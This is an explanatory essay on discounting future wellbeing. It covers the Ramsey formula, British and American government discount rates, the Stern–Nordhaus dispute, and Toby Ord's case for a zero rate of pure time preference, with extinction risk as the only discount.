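# Pure Time Discounting and Toby Ord's Case for Valuing Future Generations

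## The Ramsey formula and the economists' reasons for discounting, 1928 to 2008

Economists and moral philosophers have argued for about a century over whether a year of good life 500 years from now counts for less than a year of good life today. The question arises in public decisions whose costs and benefits are spread over time. A flood barrier, for example, costs money now and protects people for generations, so deciding whether to build it requires weighing the later benefits against the present cost. Economists do this by discounting. They multiply each future benefit by a discount factor, the weight that one unit of benefit at that later date carries today, and then add up the results.

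Hardly anyone objects to discounting future money. A pound today can earn interest, and an extra pound matters less to future people if they are richer than we are. The dispute is over whether to discount future wellbeing as well. Even at 1% a year, this would make the distant future count for almost nothing, along with most of what human extinction would destroy. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) deals with the risk of extinction, rejects discounting wellbeing.

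The Ramsey formula is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. In his 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, he asked how much of its income a nation ought to save, and he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Economists have mostly kept his mathematics but disagreed about whether he was right to reject such discounting.

### The formula

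The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic literature, starts from an imaginary planner who wants the best outcome overall. The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at a given date, multiplies it by a weight for that date, and sums over all dates:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is what each of them consumes, and u(c) is the wellbeing that this consumption produces. Δ(t) is the discount factor on wellbeing. Greaves points out that including this factor in the equation doesn't presuppose that wellbeing should be discounted, because someone who rejects all such discounting can set Δ(t) to 1 at every date.

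Suppose now that a project delivers one extra unit of consumption at time t. Its contribution to V is Δ(t) multiplied by the extra wellbeing that one more unit brings to people who already consume c(t). Both numbers can shrink as t grows. The yearly rate at which their product shrinks is the social discount rate, r, and the Ramsey formula gives its two parts:

r = δ + ηg

The first part, δ, is the wellbeing discount rate, the rate at which Δ(t) falls. It can be written as δ = ρ + h to separate two reasons for discounting. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts wellbeing only because it comes later. The extinction rate, h, is the yearly chance that humanity ends and the benefit never arrives. A planner who thinks a life in the year 2500 matters as much as a life today will set ρ at zero, but may still have a positive h because humanity might end before then.

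The growth term, ηg, adjusts for changes in wealth. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the good that another pound does them if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2. If consumption grows at 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so with η = 1 a pound given to people 35 years from now does half the good of a pound today, even if the planner cares about both groups equally. If future people are poorer than people today, g is negative, and the term makes an extra pound worth more in the future than now.

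Two features of this framework matter for extinction. First, the growth term applies to money and what it buys. A year of life does not obviously become less valuable because the person living it is rich, so for lives only δ remains. Second, the standard model takes the number of people at each date as given. Greaves notes that using the same sum to compare futures with different numbers of people also commits one to total utilitarianism, which holds that a larger sum of wellbeing is better even when it is larger because more people exist. Setting ρ to zero therefore does not by itself determine how bad it would be if future people never existed.

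At a constant rate the discount factor shrinks exponentially, and small differences in the rate turn into enormous differences in weight.

| Yearly discount on wellbeing | Weight after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 0.0000004 | about 10⁻¹³ |

At ρ = 1%, one year of good life today counts as much as about 145 such years five centuries from now. If humanity went on for ever with the same number of people living equally well, its whole future would count for only about a hundred years at today's weight. Everything after the 500th year would count for about eight months.

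### What governments use

Britain's Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, used a discount rate of 3.5% for more than two decades. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), issued in February, derived this rate from the formula by adding 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for "catastrophic risk", and a growth term of 1.0 × 2.0%. Unlike the notation above, the Treasury's uses δ for pure time preference alone and ρ for the sum of time preference and catastrophic risk. The Treasury's catastrophic risk also differs from h. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) observed that the 1% combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities".

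The same guidance discounted effects on health and life at a separate rate of 1.5%. This rate left out the growth term, on the ground that additional years of life do not lose their value as incomes rise. It applied for the first 30 years and then fell in steps, because the parameters are uncertain that far ahead. For projects lasting more than 50 years, HM Treasury told officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. It cited the economist Nicholas Stern's conclusion that such a preference was not ethically defensible where it moves wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. Removing the preference, which is half a percentage point of the standard rate, raises the weight of a benefit in 100 years from about 0.05 to 0.077.

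On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury changed the approach to discounting set out in *The Green Book* (2013), and the headline rate is now 3%. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and they will look at the rate again every five years.

Very little of the review's case for a lower rate concerned ethics. Freeman and Groom cut expected growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of rare economic disasters. That gave 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and practice in other countries. They then added one percentage point because the payoffs of a typical public project rise and fall with the economy. For projects that pay off when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommended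 only 1.5%. They left pure time preference at 0.5%, writing that some views of welfare require zero, others allow a positive number, and "high-quality empirical estimates of social preferences are scarce". They also wanted to abolish the extra calculation that leaves out time preference and have officials set out the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people could openly debate fairness between generations.

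American guidance moved in the opposite direction. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies weigh costs and benefits, issued a new circular that set a single rate of 2% for regulation. It replaced rates of 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental group EDGI. In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the new circular and restored the 2003 version. That April, OMB's director also restored the 1992 text of the companion circular on federal programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, uses the 7% rate in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, its rules for adding up the costs that agencies impose and remove. The choice of rate matters little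 over a few years, but $1 million of benefit a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at 2% and about $1,150 at 7%.

### Impatience as evidence

Economists have given two main reasons for setting ρ above zero, and one of them starts from how people behave. People borrow at interest to have things sooner, and lenders want a reward for waiting. Economists who take the descriptive approach set the discount rate from observed market rates and choices like these. Defenders of this approach add the democratic argument that a government spends its citizens' money, and officials have no mandate to replace the citizens' impatience with a philosopher's preference. Economists who take the rival prescriptive approach set the rate by ethical argument, as Ramsey did.

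One problem with the descriptive approach is that a market interest rate corresponds to r, the whole formula, while the dispute is over δ alone. To estimate δ, an economist has to subtract the growth term, which depends on η, and nobody observes η directly, so the estimate is imprecise. Real yields on British government bonds were about 2% in June 2026. With the growth rate and disaster adjustment that Freeman and Groom recommend, that yield implies a δ of 1% if η is 1 and 0.25% if η is 1.5, the two ends of their plausible range. A life 500 years away would have a weight of 0.007 at the higher δ and 0.29 at the lower.

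Yields also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of the future. British real yields spent several years far from the Green Book's rate, and Freeman and Groom attribute this to causes such as quantitative easing, the Bank of England's mass purchase of bonds, which presumably did not change the moral importance of the 26th century.

Even an accurate measurement of people's impatience would not be enough to justify discounting the welfare of future generations. Someone who takes a holiday this year instead of a better one next year is trading among parts of their own life. People living in 2500 have no part in that choice and cannot bid in today's markets. Ord, among others, denies that such choices are evidence of how much other people's lives are worth.

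Market returns matter in another way, which critics of the descriptive approach sometimes overlook. Suppose ordinary investments return 5% a year and a project for the benefit of future people returns 2%. The project is a poor way to help them, because the same money in ordinary investments would leave them richer. This is a good reason to use a high r when comparing sums of money, but it doesn't support discounting wellbeing, because it applies equally if ρ is zero. The argument also depends on someone keeping the money invested and giving it to the right people, and it doesn't apply to human extinction, for which no fund can compensate anyone.

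### The argument from excessive saving

The other reason is that a zero rate might demand too much saving. The growth theorists Tjalling Koopmans, in the 1960s, and Kenneth Arrow, in the 1990s, worried that it would oblige the present generation to save an intolerable share of its income. Investment makes the future richer, and the future is very long, so if every later year counts fully, the later benefits seem to justify almost any sacrifice now. Since no one believes that people have such a duty, the argument goes, ρ must be positive.

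The simplest version takes a few lines. Suppose that capital always earns the same return, i, and that saving is the only source of growth. A society that saves a share s of its income then grows at g = s × i. The planner should go on saving until the return on capital equals the social discount rate, so that i = ρ + ηg, leaving extinction risk aside. Putting the two together gives

s = (i − ρ) / (η × i)

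and with ρ = 0 the return cancels out, leaving s = 1/η. At η = 1.5 every generation should save two-thirds of its income. At η = 1 it should save everything, which means that the consumption for which it is saving never comes.

A higher η lowers the required saving rate, to a half of income at η = 2 and a third at η = 3. The rationale is humane: if later generations will be richer, and extra wealth does the rich little good, the poorer present generation should not have to give up so much for them. Taken alone, this reply is only partly convincing. British evidence puts η between 1 and 1.5, and a planner who picks η = 3 to get a comfortable saving rate must also accept very heavy redistribution from rich to poor today. A small ρ does not solve the problem either. With a 5% return and η = 1.5, a ρ of 1% still requires saving 53% of income. A ρ of 3% lowers this to 27%, but it also gives a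 life a hundred years away a twentieth of the weight of a life now.

Much of the alarm about a zero rate comes from assuming that capital never runs into diminishing returns. The standard textbook growth model drops that assumption and attributes long-run growth to technology. Suppose that technology raises consumption by 2% a year, population is constant, capital earns a third of national income and depreciates at 5% a year, and η is 1.5. Lowering ρ from 1% to zero then raises the best long-run saving rate, before subtracting depreciation, only modestly, from about 26% of income to about 29%.

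Another reply accepts that the demand might be excessive but denies that ρ should be used to deal with it. Philosophers distinguish between which outcomes are better and what a person has to do. Greaves explains that many ethical theories allow people to give some priority to themselves and those close to them, so a parent may buy an expensive present for a child even when the money would do more good as a gift to charity. The parent need not believe that strangers' children matter less. Similarly, a generation may be entitled to keep a good part of its income even if its descendants' lives are worth as much as its own.

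The difference shows up in choices where the present gives up nothing. Imagine that a government can prevent a disaster in 500 years or an equally deadly one in 600 years, at the same cost. At ρ = 1% the earlier disaster counts as 2.7 times as bad. Nothing in the worry about saving supports that ratio, because the present generation pays the same either way. If the trouble is that morality asks too much of the living, a cap on what they owe deals with it directly, and a discount on everyone born later is a strange substitute. The saving argument therefore seems to establish much less than a positive ρ, though anyone who wants a single equation to say both what is best and what people must do will go on feeling its pull. (Koopmans also had technical worries about adding up an infinite future, which are a separate matter.)

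### Stern and Nordhaus

Climate policy made the dispute over discounting public. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage mostly decades or centuries later, so the discount rate largely determines how much to cut now. In 2006 Stern's review for the British government called for strong and early cuts. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, favoured smaller cuts at first and deeper ones later. He attributed Stern's call for early action largely to the review's discount rate.

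Stern took the prescriptive approach. He set ρ at zero and allowed 0.1% a year for the chance of extinction, so his δ was 0.1%. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, r came to 1.4%. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach and wanted a rate that matched actual returns on capital. His models of the 1990s used δ = 3% and η = 1, which gives r = 4.3% at the same growth rate. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at 1.4% and about $15,000 at 4.3%. Because of the difference in δ alone, a planner using Stern's rate would pay almost 17 times as much to prevent the loss.

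By 2007 Nordhaus had halved δ to 1.5% and doubled η to 2, which at 1.3% growth gives a discount rate of 4.1%, nearly the old figure. This is reasonable for someone who calibrates to the market, since many pairs of δ and η fit the same return. But anyone who thinks δ expresses a moral judgement about future people will find it disconcerting that Nordhaus could halve it and, by raising η, leave the discount rate almost unchanged.

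The revision also changed what the two men disagreed about. Of the 2.7-point gap between their rates of 4.1% and 1.4%, δ accounts for 1.4 points and the growth term for 1.3. Someone who agreed entirely with Stern on the equal worth of future lives but preferred Nordhaus's η would get a rate of 2.7%, at which the $1 million loss is worth about $70,000 today. The growth term has its own weakness, because the standard model treats everyone alive at a given date as equally well off, a simplification that Greaves calls "by any standards far from innocuous". Many of those whom climate change will hurt most live in poor countries. If people there are still poorer in 2100 than today's rich emitters, the argument that future people can look after themselves does not apply to them.

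The growth term drops out when we discount lives instead of dollars, and the two economists then differ much more. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, a year of good life 500 years from now has about 0.61 of the weight of a year today. At Nordhaus's later rate of 1.5%, it has about 0.0006 of the weight, and at his earlier rate of 3%, less than a millionth.

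## Ord's argument for a zero rate, 2013 to 2020

Health economists face the difference between money and lives whenever they compare a treatment that works now with one that works decades from now, and their practice has varied a good deal. Greaves reports in *Discounting future health* that NICE, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to Britain's health service, raised its discount rate on future health from 1.5% to 3.5% in 2004. The Global Burden of Disease study stopped discounting health in its 2010 edition, for ethical reasons. The choice of rate matters even within one lifetime. At 5% a year, a death today that deprives someone of 60 healthy years counts as a loss of only 19.

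Ord encountered this problem as the founder of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge money to effective charities and which therefore has to compare charities' results. He and Robert Wiblin addressed it in a short report, *Should we discount future health benefits when considering cost-effectiveness?* (2013). One of them summarised the report for Giving What We Can in *Was Tutankhamun a billion times more important than you?* (2013). Analysts typically discounted future costs and gains at 3% to 7% a year, which Ord and Wiblin accepted for financial assets but not for health.

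Ord and Wiblin examined four reasons for discounting. Opportunity cost is a good reason when the returns come back to the investor. But if a charity pays for treatment and the patient recovers this year, the patient may earn and invest more, and the charity cannot spend those returns. Uncertainty is also a good reason, because a vaccine that is decades away may lose its funding, or the disease may disappear first. But such risks differ between projects and over time, so Ord and Wiblin wanted analysts to model them openly instead of including them in one fixed rate.

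Some economists also discount to keep sums over a very long future from becoming infinite. The report argued that a proper model seldom produces infinite totals, that such totals are informative when they do occur, and that discounting doesn't reliably prevent them. For instance, if the population grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 1%, each year adds more to the total than the year before, so the total grows without limit.

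That left pure time preference, which Ord and Wiblin rejected outright. Ord defended the same position in September 2017, when Wiblin (2017) asked him about it in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, episode 6 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. In Appendix A of his book *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) restated the case in terms of the Ramsey formula.

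### Removing the growth term

Ord accepts the growth term for discounting money, and in the podcast he called that part of discounting "very sensible". But weighing the survival of humanity means weighing wellbeing itself, so he writes in the appendix that "the ηg term should be treated as zero". He adds that, if anything, richer people have more to lose from ruin.

Leaving the growth term in would have absurd results. With growth of 2% a year and η = 1, a year of life 500 years from now would count for about a twenty-thousandth of a year today, only because the person living it would be rich. Ord suspects that philosophers and economists partly misunderstand each other, because a philosopher who defends a zero rate usually means only that ρ is zero, or that the growth term does not apply to the case being discussed.

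This step assumes that a unit of wellbeing matters equally whoever gets it. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, so they could discount later wellbeing if future people will have better lives. Greaves raises this possibility in a note, but thinks that prioritarianism is either mistaken or doesn't lead to such a discount. Even if it does, the discount would depend on how well off people are, not on when they live. If our descendants were worse off than we are, their wellbeing would count for more than ours.

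### Removing pure time preference

Without the growth term, only δ is left. Ord keeps the part of δ that reflects the risk of extinction and drops ρ. He writes that philosophers reject ρ mainly because "it is almost completely unmotivated". Anyone who proposes giving some people's wellbeing less weight needs a reason, and the mere fact that those people live later doesn't seem to be one.

The argument rests on a principle of impartiality. The 2013 report compared time preference to racism and sexism, which also make a person's interests count for less because of something irrelevant. Lloyd (2021) disagrees with the argument in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, but quotes a careful version of it by the political philosopher Simon Caney. Caney says that governments may favour people who are needier or more deserving, but that being born further into the future is not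 a property of that kind.

The best-known illustration applies pure time discounting to the past. The 2013 report used it, and Wiblin repeated it in the podcast, with Ord agreeing. Tutankhamun died about 3,300 years ago. At ρ = 1%, a year of good life in his time has 1.01³³⁰⁰, or about 180 trillion, times the weight of a year today. A year of one ancient Egyptian's life would therefore outweigh a year of life for everyone now alive more than 20,000 times over. Any rate above about 0.7% puts a single Egyptian ahead of all eight billion of us. At the 0.5% that the Green Book used for pure time preference, he would still count for about 14 million people.

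A defender of discounting can fairly object that ρ is for decisions, and nobody can now do anything for Tutankhamun. Because ρ measures distance from the moment of choice, it doesn't determine how a dead Egyptian compares with us. But the same problem arises if the choice is made in ancient Egypt. Suppose that an official at Tutankhamun's court could spare one subject a year of illness, but only by causing every person alive in 2026 to suffer a year of the same illness. A constant ρ of 1% implies that the official should have done so, which is hard to accept.

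The example is much weaker against a rate that falls over time. Lloyd thinks that nearness in time does strengthen the duty to save people, but that discounting is plausible only if the weight on later people levels off above zero. With such a schedule, the court official might be entitled to favour his contemporaries a little, but not over billions of later people. How much the far future matters then depends on where the weight stops falling. If it stops at one half, human extinction is at least half as important as it is for Ord.

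### Impatience as a bias

Economists who take the descriptive approach would justify ρ by pointing out that people are in fact impatient. Ord replied in the podcast that economists get their extra 1% or so by asking people whether they would like one benefit in a year or another in two, and that the answers depend heavily on how the question is put. He also pointed out that measured impatience is steeper over the near future than further out, so it does not follow a constant rate. This pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, leads people to abandon their own plans.

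Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, draws this as two curves that cross, and a numerical example shows the same thing. Suppose someone weights a reward t months away by 1/(1 + t), and can have either 10 units of enjoyment in six months or 14 units in eight. Today the larger reward looks better, at 14/9 = 1.56 against 10/7 = 1.43. In two months they will look equally good. After that the smaller one looks better, and by the sixth month it is worth 10 against 4.7. So the person plans to wait for the larger reward but then takes the smaller one. This never happens with a constant discount rate, because the ratio between the two weights then depends only on the two-month gap between the rewards.

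Ord concluded that putting measured impatience into public decisions is "just like finding a cognitive bias that we have" and then building it into the analysis. This is a strong criticism of the evidence. If people's impatience varies with the wording of the question and the length of the delay, no single rate describes it, and a government that uses a 1% rate cannot claim that it reflects its citizens' preferences.

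It is less clear that the reversals count against ρ itself. People break their plans because their discount rate declines, but the ρ in the standard formula is constant, so a planner who follows it is consistent. The economists Ericson and Laibson also caution that a person can favour the present without being inconsistent over time. Greaves observes that changes of preference between generations are no stranger than disagreements between different people. Voters in 2100 can care more about 2100 than we do without anyone having broken a resolution.

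### Choosing for other people

Ord's remaining claim concerns choices made on behalf of others, so it matters most for future generations. He said in the podcast that people who can't resist cake still think about the long term when they advise a child or a partner. He added that people were indifferent when economists asked them whether a social programme should deliver its benefits now or later, though he limited this to "the early bits of research on that".

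Some early research found that people discounted heavily even when choosing for strangers. In 1994 the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney published surveys of about 3,000 American households, in which people chose between programmes that would save some lives now and programmes that would save more later. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years.

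In 2003 Shane Frederick, who studies how people make decisions, asked the question in several ways. Lloyd reports the results, and the table shows some of them alongside those from the earlier survey. The last column gives the yearly discount on lives that would produce each answer.

| What people compared | Typical answer | Implied discount |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved now and in 25 years (Cropper, Aydede and Portney) | 1 now = 6 later | about 7% |
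| Lives saved now and in 100 years (Cropper, Aydede and Portney) | 1 now = 45 later | about 4% |
| Lives saved this year and in 100 years (Frederick) | 100 now = 324 later | about 1.2% |
| 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years (Frederick) | 54% chose the first | above 0.8% |
| A death from pollution next year and one in 100 years (Frederick) | 64% said "equally bad" | zero |

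Over the same hundred years, survey respondents value one life today as much as 45 later lives, about three, or exactly one, depending on how the question is worded. This strongly supports Ord's complaint that the answers are unstable. But if wording can change the answer this much, surveys in which people show no time preference are also poor evidence that they have none.

Frederick also offered people a choice between saving 300 lives in the present generation and saving 100 in each of three successive generations, and 80% preferred the even spread. Critics of discounting often cite this result, but Lloyd replies, plausibly, that it may only show a preference for equality between generations. Both options save 300 lives, so someone with no time preference could choose between them only on grounds of equality, and someone with a mild time preference might still choose the even spread because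 it is more equal. Lloyd argues similarly about the deaths from pollution that a person can think two deaths equally bad and still believe we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one.

The results that favour discounting also have defects. Frederick suspected that merely asking people to trade present lives against future ones suggests to respondents that future lives ought to count for less. Respondents may also doubt that a programme will save the promised lives a century from now. That doubt is sensible, but it concerns the chance that the benefit arrives, not ρ.

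Lloyd cites two later studies of whether people who are impatient for themselves also discount for society. Jacobs and Matthews (2012) measured private impatience with three hypothetical choices and found that more impatient people discounted the benefits of public policy less. Bechtel and colleagues (2019) used a different measure and found no correlation between private impatience and support for four policies aimed at the future. Both results help Ord's case in one respect, since they suggest that we can learn little about how people weigh others' pleasures from how they handle their own. But they also make it harder to explain away any social discounting as ordinary impatience.

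Sung (2023), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, argues that we can care more about another person's near future than about their distant future, just as we do with our own. The 2013 report was more cautious than Ord was in the podcast. It said only that people have "much lower discount rates" when asked explicitly about others, which fits the evidence better than the claim that they are indifferent to timing.

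### From bias to zero

If Ord is right and all measured impatience is a bias, economists lose their evidence for a positive ρ, but this doesn't show that ρ is zero.

In any case, Lloyd thinks that bias does not explain all of the intuition in favour of discounting. He imagines someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in 70 years. Many of the people he has asked would save the 5,000. The usual explanation for people's impatience in their own lives is that they find it hard to picture their distant future selves. But the strangers threatened by one missile are about as easy to picture as those threatened by the other, particularly if Lloyd stipulates that life will change little in 70 years.

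His evidence is informal, and it would justify a lower discount rate than it may seem to. A rate of just 0.27% a year is enough to make the nearer town the better choice. At 1%, the 6,000 later deaths would count as fewer than 3,000, and the intuition about the bunker doesn't support a rate that high.

The argument for a zero rate therefore has to rest on impartiality. The philosopher Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, accepts Henry Sidgwick's maxim that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", but finds it "especially difficult to argue for". He is writing about a person's own life, where the one who waits is also the one who benefits. Impartiality seems easier to defend between generations, because the discount harms people other than those who apply it.

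The main rival to impartiality is the view that we may favour people close to us. Greaves gives two replies for cases where a government is choosing. First, individuals may favour family and friends partly because human motivation is limited and partly because friendships would not survive strict impartiality, and neither reason applies to a formula in a Treasury manual. Second, favouring people who are alive now is different from favouring benefits that come soon. A 20-year-old today will, with luck, still be alive in 40 years, and someone who favours the living has no reason to discount her health in 2066.

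Partiality of that kind would give people now alive one weight and people not yet born a lower one. It would not justify counting people born in 2500 for less than people born in 2200. Even those who reject Ord's impartiality would therefore need another argument for a constant ρ, which lowers the weight further with each century.

### The democratic rejoinder

Some economists would object on democratic grounds that officials have no mandate to overrule their citizens' impatience. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, observed that theoretically inclined economists increasingly insisted that government must respect the time preferences of individual citizens. Robinson found this odd because one might expect economists to argue from opportunity cost and philosophers to argue from liberalism and majority rule.

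For many decisions they have a good case. If a town would sooner have a modest swimming pool this year than a better one in five years, officials have little business overruling it, since largely the same people will do the waiting and the swimming. (Greaves doubts even this much where health is concerned, because she thinks such preferences are irrational.)

The case fails when a decision harms people who have no vote. Suppose that the residents of a town vote to empty their sewage into a river, and that another town downstream drinks from it. The vote shows what the first town wants, but even a unanimous vote would have no bearing on how much illness in the second town matters. People who will live in 2500 are in the same position as the second town, except that they can't complain to the people voting now.

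Greaves mentions a better argument for favoring present people: today's taxpayers fund today's health budget, and the unborn have paid nothing into it. This may give taxpayers some claim to the services they fund. But health services also treat children, who have paid nothing either, and nobody concludes that a child's suffering counts for less. It is even harder to see how paying taxes could entitle anyone to risk the lives of future people.

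Even an official who accepts the democratic rejoinder has to decide which of the citizens' preferences to follow. The relevant one is their preference about other people's lives. Cropper, Frederick and others tried to measure it, and their estimates range from zero to about 7% a year. A citizen deciding how to vote on such a question also cannot settle it by looking up what citizens prefer.

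## Extinction risk as the only discount, from 2020

Once Ord has dropped the growth term and pure time preference, only the extinction rate, h, is left. In *The Precipice* he calls it the catastrophe rate, and he keeps it because it concerns whether a benefit will arrive at all. Suppose a government stores enough medicine to cure 1,000 people in 2500, but there is a 30% chance that nobody will be alive to use it. The expected number of cures is then 700. This lower number is a reason to spend less on the medicine, and it does not assume that a patient in 2500 matters less than a patient today.

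In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord multiplies the wellbeing at each date by d(t), which represents pure time preference, and separately by S(t), the chance that humanity survives at least until then. When ρ, the rate of pure time preference, is zero, S(t) is the only discount.

Stern's 0.1% a year is a value of h. It gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a millennium, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten millennia. If the rate never changed, humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years. A planner who ignored extinction and set ρ at 0.1% would give each future date the same weight as a planner who discounted only for extinction at that rate, so replacing ρ with h does not necessarily give the far future more weight. But h is an estimate of a real risk, which may turn out to be lower than we thought and which people can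 reduce.

### Discounting by probability

Some philosophers object even to this discount. Parfit complained that discounting for probability "mis-states our moral view", because it seems to make remote harms less important when they are only less likely. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) replies with the example of a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Before the toss, the bet is worth £5, although nobody will receive £5. In the same way, a planner can give a future person's wellbeing nine-tenths of its full weight without thinking that the person matters any less.

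The philosopher John Broome would rather have analysts list the possible futures, give each a probability and a value, and add them up. Mintz-Woo accepts that this leads to the same answer, but a discount rate spares the analyst from having to put a value on human extinction, which is difficult at best. The shortcut works for an event only if the policy under study does not change the event's probability and would make no difference once the event had happened. For a climate policy, extinction from an unrelated cause qualifies. So does a future in which everyone has left Earth, or lives sealed off from its climate. Mintz-Woo tentatively gives each of these two futures a 1% chance by 2100, which adds 0.01% a year apiece to Stern's 0.1% and makes δ 0.12%. (His range for extinction runs up to 0.42% a year, which he equates with a 50% risk by 2100. Over the 81 years from 2019 it comes to only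 about 29%.)

This is a good defence of using h to assess a sea wall, but it does not cover a programme to prevent engineered pandemics, which is meant to change the probability of extinction. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord therefore avoids a fixed rate like Stern's. He would compare possible futures of different lengths directly, so that the risk can vary over time and depend on what people choose.

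### The same risk in every century

In March 2020 Ord returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast for episode 72, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), and put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. This figure covers somewhat more than h, because an existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's potential. It is equivalent to a constant yearly rate of about 0.18%, nearly twice Stern's.

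Almost all of that risk comes from human activities, such as engineering diseases and building nuclear weapons, which people can in principle change. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 540 million. Ord puts natural risk at roughly one in 10,000 per century.

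Discounting does not come up in the episode's chapter on climate change, the subject that divided Stern and Nordhaus. The relevant passages come later, when Ord describes a simple model of the value of reducing existential risk. He had set it out six years earlier in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014), and it also appears in Appendix E of *The Precipice*. In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r, of ending everything (r here is not the social discount rate). People alive now can change the risk only in their own century.

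Suppose that a century counts only if humanity gets through it. The chance of getting through this one is 1 − r, the chance of getting through the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If we remove this century's risk, humanity is certain to get through it, and each later term loses one factor of (1 − r):

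V′ = v[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v/r

The difference between v/r and v(1 − r)/r is exactly v, whatever r is.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Value with this century's risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1v | 2v |
| 1 in 6 | 5v | 6v |
| 1% | 99v | 100v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 1,000v |

When extinction risk is high, there is a lot of danger to remove but not much future to save, and the reverse holds when it is low. Wiblin liked this as an answer to people who won't work on preventing extinction because they think it unlikely, though his co-host Arden Koehler found it "suspicious". It does count against their reasoning, since anyone who believes the risk is small must also believe the future at stake is long.

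The model gives much less support to the claim that preventing extinction matters more than anything else. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that on this model the work is "important, but not overwhelmingly so". With eight billion people, v is about 800 billion years of life, so reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as ten years of life for everyone on Earth. That is a lot, but far less than the trillions of future lives usually cited in arguments about extinction. Ord's rejection of ρ is thus not enough to make the distant future dominate, because a constant h of one in six per century makes the whole future worth only as much as five centuries like this one.

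The result changes if people today can also reduce the risk in all later centuries. Halving a permanent risk of 50% per century raises humanity's expected lifespan from two centuries to four, and halving a permanent risk of 1% raises it from 100 to 200. (These figures are Ord's and include the century in which humanity dies out, so they are one higher than those in the table.) Ord thinks some work on extinction risk does this by making humanity better at managing risk in general. Such work reduces the discount rate itself.

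### When the risk is uncertain

Nobody knows what the risk will be in later centuries, and this uncertainty matters more than it may seem. Wiblin suggested giving equal chances to the risk rising, staying the same and falling. Ord connected this with the economist Martin Weitzman's work on uncertain discount rates, and illustrated it with constant risks of 50%, 2% and one in a million per century. The table gives the chance of survival in each case and the average of the three. The last column shows the risk humanity would face in the following century if it had lasted that long.

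| Centuries from now | Risk of 50% | Risk of 2% | Risk of one in a million | Average | Risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.99999 | 0.61 | 0.9% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.13 | 0.9999 | 0.38 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.999 | 0.33 | one in a million |

The average risk today is 17%, close to Ord's estimate. A planner who applied that 17% to every century would give humanity a 15% chance of surviving ten centuries and practically none of surviving 100. The planner should average the chances of survival, not the risks. If humanity is still here in 1,000 centuries, it was almost certainly never in the world with a 50% risk, so that world shouldn't affect how we discount a date so far away.

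The three worlds are worth 1, 49 and 999,999 centuries, an average of about 333,000, and the safest world supplies more than 99.9% of the total. This is why Ord writes in Appendix A that we should discount the far future as if we lived in the safest world we find plausible. The weight on distant centuries settles near a third rather than one, because we have a one-third chance of being in that world. Even if the chance were only 1%, the expected future would still be about 10,000 centuries.

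Economists disputed Weitzman's result for a while. He had averaged a project's present values under different discount rates. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging the project's value at its end date gives the opposite answer, with the effective rate rising towards the highest possible rate. According to Greaves, most participants in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why it holds. The puzzle does not affect extinction risk, because S(t) is a probability. If three worlds are equally likely, humanity's chance of surviving to a given date is the average of its chances in the three.

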